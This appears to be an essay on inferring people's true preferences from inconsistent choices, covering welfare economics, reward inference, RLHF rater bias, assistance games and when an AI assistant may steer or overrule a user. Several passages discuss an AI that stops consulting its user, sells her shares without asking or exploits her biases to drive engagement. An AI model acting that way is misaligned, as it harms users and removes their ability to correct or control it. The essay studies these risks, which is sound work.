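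Another defence of purification uses a kind of rationality that the philosopher John Broome describes, in which a person's attitudes fit together, however she came by them. This defence makes no claim about how people reason. For example, if Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and believes that the choice is up to him, then he should also intend to choose the fruit. His purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes all fit together but otherwise changed as little as possible, whether or not a more rational self exists within him.

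This avoids the inner rational agent, but brings back the problem of which attitude to change. Joe could become coherent with a single change, by giving up either his preference for the cake or his intention to stay healthy. A defender can follow Hausman in treating preferences as evidence about welfare, and use other evidence to break the tie. Health is generally good for people, so we should keep Joe's intention to stay healthy. If he consistently preferred cake and had no conflicting aims, his preference would outweigh this general evidence.

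The tie-breaker is sensible in Joe's case, but it comes from an observer's beliefs about what is good for people, so it is no longer quite true that Joe is better off as judged by himself. It also requires some general knowledge about the options. Lowering the mug owner's selling price or raising her choosing price would make her consistent, but nobody has general knowledge about how much a person ought to like a mug.

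Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, present the difficulty as an impossibility result. They identify four axioms behind the various ways in which economists define welfare. Roughly, these are

- normative individualism: what counts is the individual's own preferences
- behavioural context-independence: her choices don't vary with the context
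- normative context-independence: the preferences that count for her welfare don't vary with the context
- consumer sovereignty: the preferences that count are the ones she acts on

The woman with the mug breaks the second axiom because the preferences she acts on vary with the context. An economist therefore has to give up either the third axiom, that the preferences that count do not vary with context, or the fourth, that the preferences people act on are the ones that count. Purification keeps the third, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that this is hard to justify for someone whose behaviour does depend on context. They conclude that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones "might be impossible". An economist could still purify preferences in particular cases, such as when someone has misread a price.

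### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, a critic of the idea of an inner rational agent, thinks economists should stop trying to say which option is better for a person. On his opportunity criterion, a person is better off whenever she gains new options and keeps all her old ones. If she can choose between a mug and nothing, she gains when someone adds the option of $5. We don't need to know whether she will take the $5, or would take it on another day.

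Sugden's reason is partly that economists should advise people themselves, whereas most of the others imagine advising a well-meaning planner who needs to know what is good for people. He wants to recommend only arrangements that each person could see are in her interest. Someone who knows that her choices change with the context can still want to be free to make them.

The criterion doesn't apply to most decisions, because they add some options and remove others. If the assistant replaces an account that allows withdrawals with one that pays more interest but doesn't, neither account offers everything the other does, so the criterion doesn't rank them. Extra options can also be unwelcome. A man trying to save may be glad he can't get at his money. Sugden could reply that offering him a locked account alongside his ordinary one adds an option, but an offer to unlock it early would also add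 an option, and he may not want it.

Thoma accepts much of Sugden's criticism of purification and thinks its defenders face a dilemma. If hidden consistent preferences are actual states of mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgment, which isn't a plausible description of people who make Allais's choices. If the preferences are only hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. Thoma might have no desire to read if she knew everything ever published, but that wouldn't show that reading doesn't interest her now.

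Thoma thinks welfare can still be measured by a person's basic desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. People construct preferences from these desires when they have to choose, and can make mistakes in doing so. This gives a rationale for Bernheim and Rangel's method. When someone always picks one option over another, and there is no sign of a misunderstanding, that option probably serves their desires better. When their choices vary with the context, their desires may be too vague to decide between the options, and the analyst shouldn't rank them more precisely than those desires allow. This interpretation doesn't require an inner rational agent, and it fits Sugden's own account of how attention affects choice. Thoma concludes that Sugden's criticism doesn't justify giving up on ranking options altogether.

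Her argument is convincing as a defence of saying less, but an analyst may not always be able to distinguish a person whose desires are vague from one who has failed to apply them, given how many failures went undetected in the 2026 experiments. Thoma also raises a difficulty for her own position. Under the method, others defer to people's ends but may overrule their choice of means. If we respect someone's judgment even when she is wrong about what is good for her, it isn't obvious why we should stop when she is wrong about how to get it.

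### What to do about the shares

The user's shares resemble the mug. Suppose that if she had cash, she would pay at most $2,400 for them, but now that she owns them, she won't sell for less than $3,900. The market price is $3,000. Each view gives the assistant different instructions:

| View | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein | Estimate what she would do with full attention, information and self-control, and steer her towards it |
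| Hausman | Find out which of her aims matter most to her and whether she regrets keeping the shares, and judge from that |
| Coherent attitudes | Look for the smallest change that would make her attitudes fit together, and use general knowledge about saving to break ties |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Clear up any misunderstanding, then treat keeping and selling as unranked |
| Sugden | Make sure that she can sell easily, and leave the choice to her |

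Suppose she believes that a share always returns to the price its owner paid. On every view, the assistant has a reason to tell her this is false. But under conditions Bernheim set out in 2016, the false belief makes her choice a mistake only if she would have chosen differently without it. If she learns the truth and still keeps the shares, the assistant can no longer appeal to her false belief.

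The electricity bill is an easier case. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that when energy companies sell the same product at different prices, it is reasonable to treat paying more as a mistake. But this assumes that customers care only about the electricity, and this user may not.

The gifts to relatives are a problem for Hausman's view in particular. He counts preferences as good evidence of welfare only when they are self-interested, and the user may send the money for her relatives' sake. An assistant that measures her welfare his way could find that she would be better off keeping the money, even though she has made no mistake. It would need a further reason not to interfere, such as respect for her right to decide how to use her own money.

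Bernheim and Rangel's advice seems the most defensible for the shares at $3,000, provided the assistant has checked that she understands her position. The assistant has no good reason to decide that her valuation as an owner is the wrong one. If the price rose to $4,200 and her valuations stayed the same, the assistant could recommend selling, because she would prefer the money whether or not she already owned the shares.

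## Can a system learn from behaviour which choices are errors?

Economists who purify preferences usually study one kind of choice at a time and decide for themselves what counts as a mistake. A budgeting assistant would have to judge mistakes in everything its user buys, so its designer would like it to learn from the user's behaviour both what she wants and where she goes wrong. Machine-learning researchers call the first task reward inference, where a reward is a number for how well an action or outcome serves a person's goals. But inferring what she wants from her choices depends on knowing which of them are mistakes.

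### The noisy chooser

If a program assumes that people always pick the best option, it can't make sense of a single slip. Most researchers therefore assume that people pick better options more often, but not always. The usual formula is

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)),

where P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, Q(a) is the value of that option to her, and β is her assumed rationality. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she picks the best option almost every time. With two options, A and B, the formula becomes

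P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)])).

Suppose the user buys lunch from one of two cafés and picks café A 73 percent of the time. The formula gives 73 percent whenever β multiplied by the difference in value equals 1, which can happen in many ways:

| Assumed β | Q(A) − Q(B) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She prefers A and chooses fairly carelessly |
| 2 | 0.5 | She prefers A by less and chooses more carefully |
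| −1 | −1 | She prefers B and tends to pick the café she likes less |

The first two rows differ only in how much she prefers A. This doesn't matter if the assistant just needs a ranking, but it does when she chooses more carefully on some days than others. If she picks A only 62 percent of the time on busy days, either the difference in value or β has halved. The third row reverses her preference. No number of observed lunches could rule it out, so designers do so by assuming, sensibly, that people tend to choose what they want.

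The formula also treats mistakes as random slips that average out over time, but the user who plans to switch electricity supplier and puts it off every evening keeps making the same mistake. If switching is better for her by 1 and β is 1, the formula predicts that she will stay with her old supplier on 27 percent of evenings, so the chance of her staying thirty evenings in a row is less than one in a hundred million billion. A program that relies on the formula will infer that she prefers her old supplier, with more confidence each evening. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. A program might predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

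### One behaviour, many goals

A better formula would not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a goal and a planner. Her goal, R, assigns a number to every action in every situation. Her planner, p, turns the goal into behaviour and contains all her skill and biases. Her behaviour, π, is what she does in every situation, so π = p(R).

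They then give the observer more than any company could collect, which is complete knowledge of π, including what she would do in situations that never arise. The observer only has to split π into a planner and a goal. But any goal at all will fit, because the observer can combine it with a planner that ignores goals and simply produces π. For the user with the electricity bill and the gifts to relatives, the possible splits include these:

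| Planner | Goal | What an assistant serving that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores goals and does what she does | None, since all outcomes are equally good | Anything |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate score | To do exactly what she does | Leave everything alone |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate score | To do anything except what she does | Undo everything |
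| Pursues goals fairly well but avoids tedious comparisons | To support her family and save money | Switch her supplier and keep the gifts |
| Reverses any goal, then plans like the row above | To let her family down and waste money | Keep the dear supplier and stop the gifts |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three splits degenerate. Only the fourth looks like a description of a person, but all five predict her behaviour perfectly.

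When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Given a program for a planner and a goal, one short instruction (apply the planner to the goal) produces the behaviour. So no split that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
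2. A few extra lines turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three degenerate splits.
3. The degenerate splits are therefore about as short as any split that fits.

The human-looking split is probably longer, because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't. For instance, it has to specify how much of what she pays for chocolate, and how much of what she pays for wine, is due to an irrelevant number she saw beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture, and someone who expects psychologists to find a short theory of human error could reject it. But the fifth row doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both planner and goal takes very little code, so the exact opposite of her true goal is always about as simple as the goal itself. (All of this assumes a programming language in which such small operations are short, and "reasonable"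 languages are hard to define.)

Their poker example shows how the reversal could arise in ordinary life. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his manner, that he has the tens. These opposite goals lead to the same call. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but we would still be relying on assumptions about how goals lead to actions.

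An assistant that knows nothing about the user's goal has no safe option either. Suppose it must sell or keep her shares, and the right decision is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. Either choice could leave her 2 points short of the best result. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected shortfall to 1, the lowest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem by Everitt and colleagues: whatever an agent does, there is some goal for which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

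People still routinely work out each other's goals, and often agree about them. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Their result doesn't rule out that a machine could work out our goals if someone gives it similar assumptions.

### What a normative assumption has to supply

A normative assumption is a premise about which behaviour counts as error, and observed behaviour cannot supply that premise. The budgeting assistant has to assume that the user's actions respond to her goals at all, which rules out the first row of the table, and that they usually serve those goals, which rules out the third and fifth. Hardly anyone would dispute either of these. The assistant must also assume that some of her actions are mistakes, because otherwise the second row would remain and it would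 never correct anything.

Identifying which actions are mistakes is the difficult part. Buying more expensive electricity, for example, is a mistake if the customer overlooked a cheaper option, but not if they chose to stay loyal to their supplier.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of the assumptions a system might need. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Others are that moral values matter more than tastes, and that a system should discount a person's unconscious prejudices and fears. The assumption about anger seems too obvious to write down, but a person could reasonably reject the one about moral values, at least for small moral concerns and strong tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to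 write by hand. They also suspect that programmers add such assumptions without noticing when correcting "obvious" errors in a system or labelling its training data.

### Building the bias into the model

Evans and colleagues replaced random slips with specific kinds of error. Their program allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. Thirty days in advance, the same two sums are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110.

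The researchers tested the program on simulated walks through a small town. One walker sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another takes a longer route that avoids the shop. One test used three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café by the longer route. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The new program, which did, gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café, and 54 percent of the 50 people who saw the same walks thought she did.

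That is only 27 people out of 50, so it is weak evidence that most people would agree with the program. Even perfect agreement would show only that the program interprets behaviour as people do, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgment. The program also treats the value of each meal before discounting as the walker's real preference, which assumes that the plan she makes at a distance counts for more than the desire she feels at the shop door. Critics of the inner rational agent, who doubted that Joe's regret in front of the mirror reveals his true self, would want a reason for this assumption.

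A system that assumes the wrong human bias may do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, but a system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

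Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the system already knows the goal in some of the tasks. They then simulated people moving around a grid towards rewards, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and trained a neural network to imitate how they planned. To score each method, they planned as well as possible for the goal it had inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. For a simulated person with no biases, the results were as follows:

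| Method | Share of true reward earned | Moves predicted correctly on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning formula | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, goals known for some tasks | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no such starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last method predicted moves best but learned almost nothing about the goal. The exact formula identified the goal almost perfectly, even though it predicted moves worst. Several moves are often equally good, so a wrong prediction can be harmless. A company therefore can't tell whether its system has learned what customers want from how well the system predicts what they do.

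The exact formula's advantage didn't hold for everyone. Across twelve simulated people, half of whom also chose noisily, the formula earned an average of 72 percent of the reward, compared with 86 and 90 percent for the learned planners that were given a starting point. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need a middle way between learning everything from data and relying on known biases.

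A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated driver who has to merge between other cars. If she plans far ahead, she merges in the same way however much she cares about speed. If she is short-sighted, she tries to overtake when she cares a lot about speed and merges when she doesn't, so the mistake of trying to overtake shows that she cares a lot about speed. A program that knew how the driver planned had to infer which of four possible sets of goals she had. After watching the far-sighted driver, it gave the true set a probability of about 25 percent on (geometric) average, about the same as guessing. After watching the most short-sighted driver, it gave the true set about 50 percent.

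Random errors can help for a similar reason. Someone who always picks the better café reveals which one she prefers but not by how much. Someone with a β of 1 picks the better café 73 percent of the time if it is better by 1 unit and 62 percent if it is better by 0.5, so how often she picks it shows how strong her preference is. But the observer has to know her β. When Chan and colleagues had a program treat a person with a systematic bias as only noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her behaviour altogether. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often good enough.

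These results come from simulations, in which the researchers know the true goal because they wrote it. Chan and colleagues say they didn't use real people because checking the program's answers would have required finding out what each person really wanted, and any method for doing that could also be biased.

A system that learns a person's biases also learns how to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a service that recommends one video a day and tries to get the user to watch to the end, as engagement-driven feeds do. A version given information about both the user's preferences and her weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers, got her to finish the video 77 percent of the time but left her 2.4 points worse off than if she had done something else. A version that always chose the video she would like most got her to finish only 46 percent of the time but left her about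 3 points better off. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that giving a system information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous than giving it information about their values. However, the version that started with only her preferences also left her worse off, and did more harm as it learned which tricks worked. The service's goal seems to have mattered more than the information it started with.

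### Recent work on feedback, learning and recommendations

Developers use the noisy-choice model when they train language models from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model, a learned score that is higher for the answers raters prefer. They usually give every comparison the same β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it instead. A second language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the comparison then gets

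β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[θ − D])),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and a choice with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. At 0.05, the formula expects raters to choose almost at random, so the reward model learns very little from the comparison.

Horter and colleagues report that this made language models less likely to prefer biased answers, without harming their performance on unrelated tasks, even when most of the training choices were biased. But they simulated those choices by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, and they relied on the datasets' labels for which answer was biased. Probability theory justifies some of those labels, since "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" can't be more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", whatever anyone values. But one of the datasets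 also covers sunk costs, and a person who thinks she owes something to her earlier decisions may not agree that she is making a mistake.

For some types of bias, the second language model consistently rated the unbiased answer as the more biased one. This is a small, practical case of the reversal in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Horter and colleagues corrected it by using 20 human-labelled examples for each type to determine which direction was right.

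Raters can also give misleading feedback without being biased. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater comparing two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a longer, safer one. A rater who believes the car drives very well may prefer the cliff route, and one who doubts it may prefer the longer route, even though both weigh speed against safety in the same way. A reward model that ignores these beliefs would treat the raters as having different values. The paper also reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities changed the preferences they reported.

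Other people choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. It first considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best single choice shrinks towards zero over time. If a program always guesses that her latest choice is her favourite, its guesses will in total fall short by little more than her own choices do. But the program can't always find out how much she likes the other kinds. Once she watches only thrillers, it may not be able to tell whether she likes comedies almost as much or hates them.

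If she keeps choosing noisily while her estimates of her own tastes become accurate, a program that knows β and the sum of the values can recover each value from how often she picks each kind of film. Both results assume that she learns from experience. That is plausible for films, which people can judge after watching them, but much less so for retirement savings, where she may not discover a mistake for thirty years.

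A user may not be able to tell from a system's recommendations whether it has learned her preferences correctly. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) describes an AI system that may misread the list of options before picking the one it ranks highest. Suppose a user ranks an ordinary savings account first, a current account second and a locked account last, and the assistant misreads "locked account" as another name for the ordinary one. Whichever accounts she asks about, it never recommends one that she likes less than another on her list. Yet it may rank locked accounts above everything else, in which case it will start recommending them if an update corrects the misreading.

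Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations reveal the system's ranking if the system keeps the options distinct when it interprets them, so that one list appears to contain another only when it really does. The user could then compare this ranking with her own. A complete test would take a long time, because ten accounts can form 1,023 different lists. The comparison also requires her to have a definite ranking, which the owner of the shares may not have.

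### Asking, regret and reflection

Asking the user would not by itself show which of her choices are errors, because her answers are behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how she would answer any question, and still can't tell whether her answers reflect her goal or a bias in her planner.

To learn from a user's answer why she is overpaying for electricity, the assistant has to assume how often loyal and inattentive customers would give that answer. Suppose it starts by treating loyalty and inattention as equally likely reasons. It shows her both bills, and she says to leave things as they are. If 90 percent of loyal customers would say this and only 10 percent of inattentive ones, the probability that she is loyal rises from 50 to 90 percent. If inattentive customers would say it just as often as loyal ones, because they can't be bothered to think about it, the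 probability stays at 50 percent. To measure these rates, someone would first need to know which customers are loyal.

There are reasons to doubt what people say about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that how people assess their own values changes with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. They conclude that a system can't simply adopt a person's own view of her rationality, since that view depends on her history and on how she is asked. Gorman and Armstrong note that Netflix began by using customers' ratings, another kind of self-report, but found data on what they watched more useful for its business. But behaviour can also mislead. In one study they describe, people clicked more because they couldn't find what they were looking for.

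Even so, it seems better than the alternatives to assume that people are usually right about what they want when they are calm and well informed. Most people would accept this assumption about themselves, and anyone it is applied to can dispute the result. Regret is useful in a similar way, though as with Joe and the cake, the smoker's regret counts for more if he also feels it while lighting a cigarette. Reflection is useful too, under the conditions that the experiments on reconsidered choices suggested.

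### Staying uncertain about the goal

The assistant can also remain unsure about the user's goal and let her decide. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the version devised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that version, the machine can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person approve it or switch the machine off.

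Suppose the assistant estimates that selling the shares is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to the user. Selling without asking is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks and she always decides correctly, she approves only when selling is worth +6, so asking is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 on average. Asking is worth more because she knows which of the two values is correct.

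If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.5 × (1 − e) × 6 − 0.5 × e × 4 = 3 − 5e,

which is better than selling without asking only if e is less than 0.4. And if the assistant is certain that selling is worth +6, asking is worth only 6(1 − e), so even a small chance of error is a reason not to ask. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this. A machine that helps a fully rational person always has reason to stay under her control, but with a person whose rationality is limited, this requires the machine to represent its uncertainty about what she wants.

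The outcome then depends on e, which the assistant can't learn from her behaviour alone. Suppose she has refused to sell three times. If the designer assumed that reluctance to sell at a loss is a bias, the assistant treats each refusal as a mistake, raises its estimate of e, and eventually sells without asking. If the designer assumed that the reluctance is part of what she wants, the assistant treats the same refusals as reasons to keep the shares. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine that served an irrational person's goals as well as possible would take control away from her, though they add that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination. Assistance games therefore still need a normative assumption. But a system that is also unsure which assumption is right will ask more often than one that already assumes she is irrational, so a wrong assumption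 will do less damage.

Benavoli and colleagues describe one way a system could overestimate e. Someone who has to choose between options she can't rank may look inconsistent, as the emigrant did, so the machine may stop consulting her on the decisions she finds hardest. Raters who compare a language model's answers may also look inconsistent if the form makes them pick one. Benavoli and colleagues recommend dropping the assumption that people can rank everything. The assistant could then offer "I can't say" alongside "keep" and "sell", and not count it as a mistake when she chooses it.

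## When may a system steer or overrule a person for that person's own good?

Suppose a user keeps her falling shares because she believes that a share always returns to the price its owner paid, and she has said that she would sell if she stopped believing it. The assistant has good grounds to think her choice is an error, but that alone doesn't entitle it to sell the shares for her. Selling them would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Many people object to paternalism even when the one interfering is right.

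### Mill's case for liberty

The best-known objection comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill allowed society to use force against an adult to protect other people, but not to protect her from herself. Others may advise her, argue with her and beg her to reconsider, but they must let her decide.

Mill argued that a person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, and that she has the most to lose from a mistake. Outsiders rely on general rules, which may be wrong or may not fit her case. He also thought that judgment, like muscle, develops only with use, and that society learns from "experiments in living" that most of its members would never try.

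Of the arguments against overruling people for their own good, software most weakens the one that they know their own interests best. An assistant with five years of bank records may know better than its user what she will spend in December. But if it made all her financial decisions, even correctly, she would get no practice at making them, and if it steered millions of people towards the same way of living, there would be fewer experiments to learn from. Many philosophers add a reason that doesn't depend on consequences, which is that she has authority over her own life, much as a country has authority over its own affairs even if a neighbour would run them better.

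Mill made exceptions for children and, notoriously, for whole societies he considered backward. People can easily mistake an unfamiliar culture for an inability to choose.

### Uninformed choices and informed ones

Mill also discusses a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because he wants to cross the river and doesn't want to fall into it. Philosophers now call this soft paternalism, which means interfering only when a choice is uninformed or involuntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism interferes even when the choice is informed and voluntary. (Some writers use "soft" differently, for any paternalism that works by gentle means.)

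A soft paternalist has a reason to step in as long as the user believes that share prices always recover. If she learns that they don't and keeps the shares anyway because selling would feel like defeat, only a hard paternalist would sell them. A soft paternalist could also let the assistant deal with her electricity bill if she has decided to switch but keeps putting it off, because the assistant would be carrying out her own decision.

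The philosopher Joel Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, and demanded more of it when the possible harm is graver or harder to undo. By that standard, the assistant can let her overpay by $10, but should hold a transfer of her life savings to a stranger until she confirms that she understands it. But the standard can't be so high that every bias makes a choice involuntary, because soft paternalism would then permit interference with almost anything.

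Sarah Conly argues forcefully for hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She says that people often choose bad means to their own ends even when they have the facts, so a small restriction that prevents a large loss gives them more of what they want. Her argument is persuasive where nearly everyone shares the end, as with seat-belt laws. It is less persuasive for the shares, because people disagree about how much the feeling of defeat should count. A legislature also debates a seat-belt law in public and applies it to everyone, and voters can have it repealed. A company's assistant that overrules one user in private gives that user none of these protections.

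### Six ways to intervene

Overruling a person is the most extreme way an assistant can intervene. The table lists six ways, roughly in order of how much choice they leave her, using the electricity bill as the example.

| Means | What the assistant does | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tells her that a rival would charge $10 less | The information is true, relevant and worth her time |
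| Asking for confirmation | Asks whether she really wants to renew at $130 | There are signs that she may not have meant the choice, and enough is at stake to interrupt her |
| Teaching a better method | Shows her how to work out a bill from a price list | She will face similar choices again and wants to learn |
| Changing a default | Switches her unless she objects within 30 days | Most people in her position would want it, objecting is easy, and she can switch back |
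| Filtering options | Shows her only the three cheapest suppliers | She can't sensibly compare them all, accepts price as the criterion, and can open the full list |
| Overriding | Switches her after she has said no | She faces grave and lasting harm and her refusal is clearly uninformed or involuntary, or she asked in advance for this refusal not to count |

On these terms, nothing about a $10 overpayment could justify overriding her.

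Asking people to choose can itself be paternalistic. Sunstein points out in *Forcing people to choose is paternalistic* that people often don't want to choose, and making them do so overrides that wish and uses up their limited attention. Teaching the user a method for making decisions, which some psychologists call "boosting", also takes her time, but she can keep using the method after she cancels the assistant.

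A rough calculation shows why designers like defaults. Suppose 100 customers pay too much for electricity. Eighty are inattentive and would each gain $120 a year by switching. The other 20 are loyal to their supplier and would each lose the equivalent of $200 by switching. Eight of the inattentive customers would switch if sent a message, and 32 would agree to switch if asked directly. Five of the loyal customers would miss the notice about a new default.

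| Means | Gain to inattentive customers | Loss to loyal customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | 8 × $120 = $960 | $0 | $960 |
| Asking | 32 × $120 = $3,840 | $0 | $3,840 |
| Changing the default | 80 × $120 = $9,600 | 5 × $200 = $1,000 | $8,600 |
| Overriding | 80 × $120 = $9,600 | 20 × $200 = $4,000 | $5,600 |

The default has the best total result, but the five loyal customers it leaves worse off had made no mistake. If the switch were hard to reverse and cost each of them $2,000, the default would produce a net loss of $400, and asking would be the best of the four options.

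### Nudges and choice engines

Thaler and Sunstein call a measure a nudge if it predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. Their main argument is that influence is often unavoidable. A cafeteria director has to put the food in some order, and an employer has to set some default for people who never fill in the pension form. Since people can still choose otherwise, Thaler and Sunstein argue, the default may as well be the one that serves them best.

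The argument shows that somebody has to choose a default, but not that they should choose it to benefit the people it affects. The director could put the food in alphabetical order, but if she knows this leaves most customers worse off by their own standards, she would have to explain why alphabetical order matters more.

A default that suits most people will still be wrong for others. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of home energy reports, letters meant to save households money and reduce pollution. Some people would pay not to receive them, so it would be better to send them only to people who want them and would benefit. Sunstein proposes AI systems that would tailor such help to each consumer. They would counter missing information and biases that produce "internalities", the harms people do to their future selves. Because consumers care about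 different things, he wants these systems to be highly personalised and to leave people largely free to choose otherwise.

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) adds that such engines might nudge or even require consumers to take account of harm to others. That would not be paternalism, and Mill's principle doesn't rule it out.

Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use choice engines to exploit people's biases, and his chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the engines may show biases of their own. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) nevertheless argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome their mistakes.

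Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay on that paper, argues that the greatest danger is that choice engines might work. In the essay's reconstruction, Sunstein argues that liberals defend free choice because the chooser knows best, and that AI now knows better. If knowledge were the only reason to let people choose, every improvement in AI would weaken the case for letting them. But better AI doesn't weaken Mill's point about practice or the idea that a person has authority over her own life.

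### What a benevolent planner would need to know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that anyone knows enough to steer people well. They argued in 2009 that a paternalist would need to know what people truly prefer, how strong each bias is, how biases interact, what people already do to control themselves, how a new policy would affect those efforts, and how all of this varies from person to person.

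Even a well-meant correction can leave a person worse off if the error it removes was offsetting another. Suppose a user would save $300 a month if she made no mistakes. She underestimates her future medical costs, which lowers her saving by $100, and overestimates the risk of losing her job, which raises it by $80, so she saves $280, close to the right amount. An assistant that corrected only her fear about her job would reduce her saving to $200.

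Sunstein's choice engines are a partial reply, because a system that knows each customer well doesn't have to treat them all alike. If a customer has asked her sister to check her spending, the system could detect this and avoid disrupting the arrangement. But however much data it has about her, it still needs a normative assumption to identify which of her choices are errors.

A defender of nudges can also say that leaving things alone requires just as much faith. Sellers have already designed most of the choices a person faces, and they weren't trying to correct her biases. That is a good reason not to assume that existing defaults suit her. But it doesn't supply the knowledge that Rizzo and Whitman say is missing. It therefore supports informing and asking her much more than overriding her, because she can then add what the assistant doesn't know.

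### The objection from manipulation

A planner with perfect knowledge might still treat people badly. A default works partly because people don't get round to changing it, so an assistant that switches inattentive customers by default relies on the inattention it is supposed to correct. It gets the right result without giving anyone a reason. An AI system could also learn which wording works on each user, and nobody else would see what it had told them.

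One reply is that many nudges, such as calorie labels and reminders, only help people notice relevant facts. Thaler and Sunstein also accept a publicity principle, which bars officials from using a nudge they would be unwilling to defend openly. This excludes the worst cases, but an official could defend a default in a speech the people it affects never hear. It would be better for the assistant to tell the user at the time what it has changed, why, and whether its maker earns anything from the change. If the default stops working once she knows this, it probably wasn't serving a preference of hers.

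### How much do nudges change?

In 2022, Mertens and three colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications. The average effect was d = 0.43, meaning that nudged people differed from others by 0.43 standard deviations in the intended direction. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 67 percent of nudged people would do better than the average person who wasn't nudged, compared with 50 percent if nudges did nothing.

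Researchers publish successful experiments more often than failed ones, which inflates such averages. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several corrections for this bias.

| Nudges | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
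| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Nudges about personal finance | 0.23 | 0.00 |

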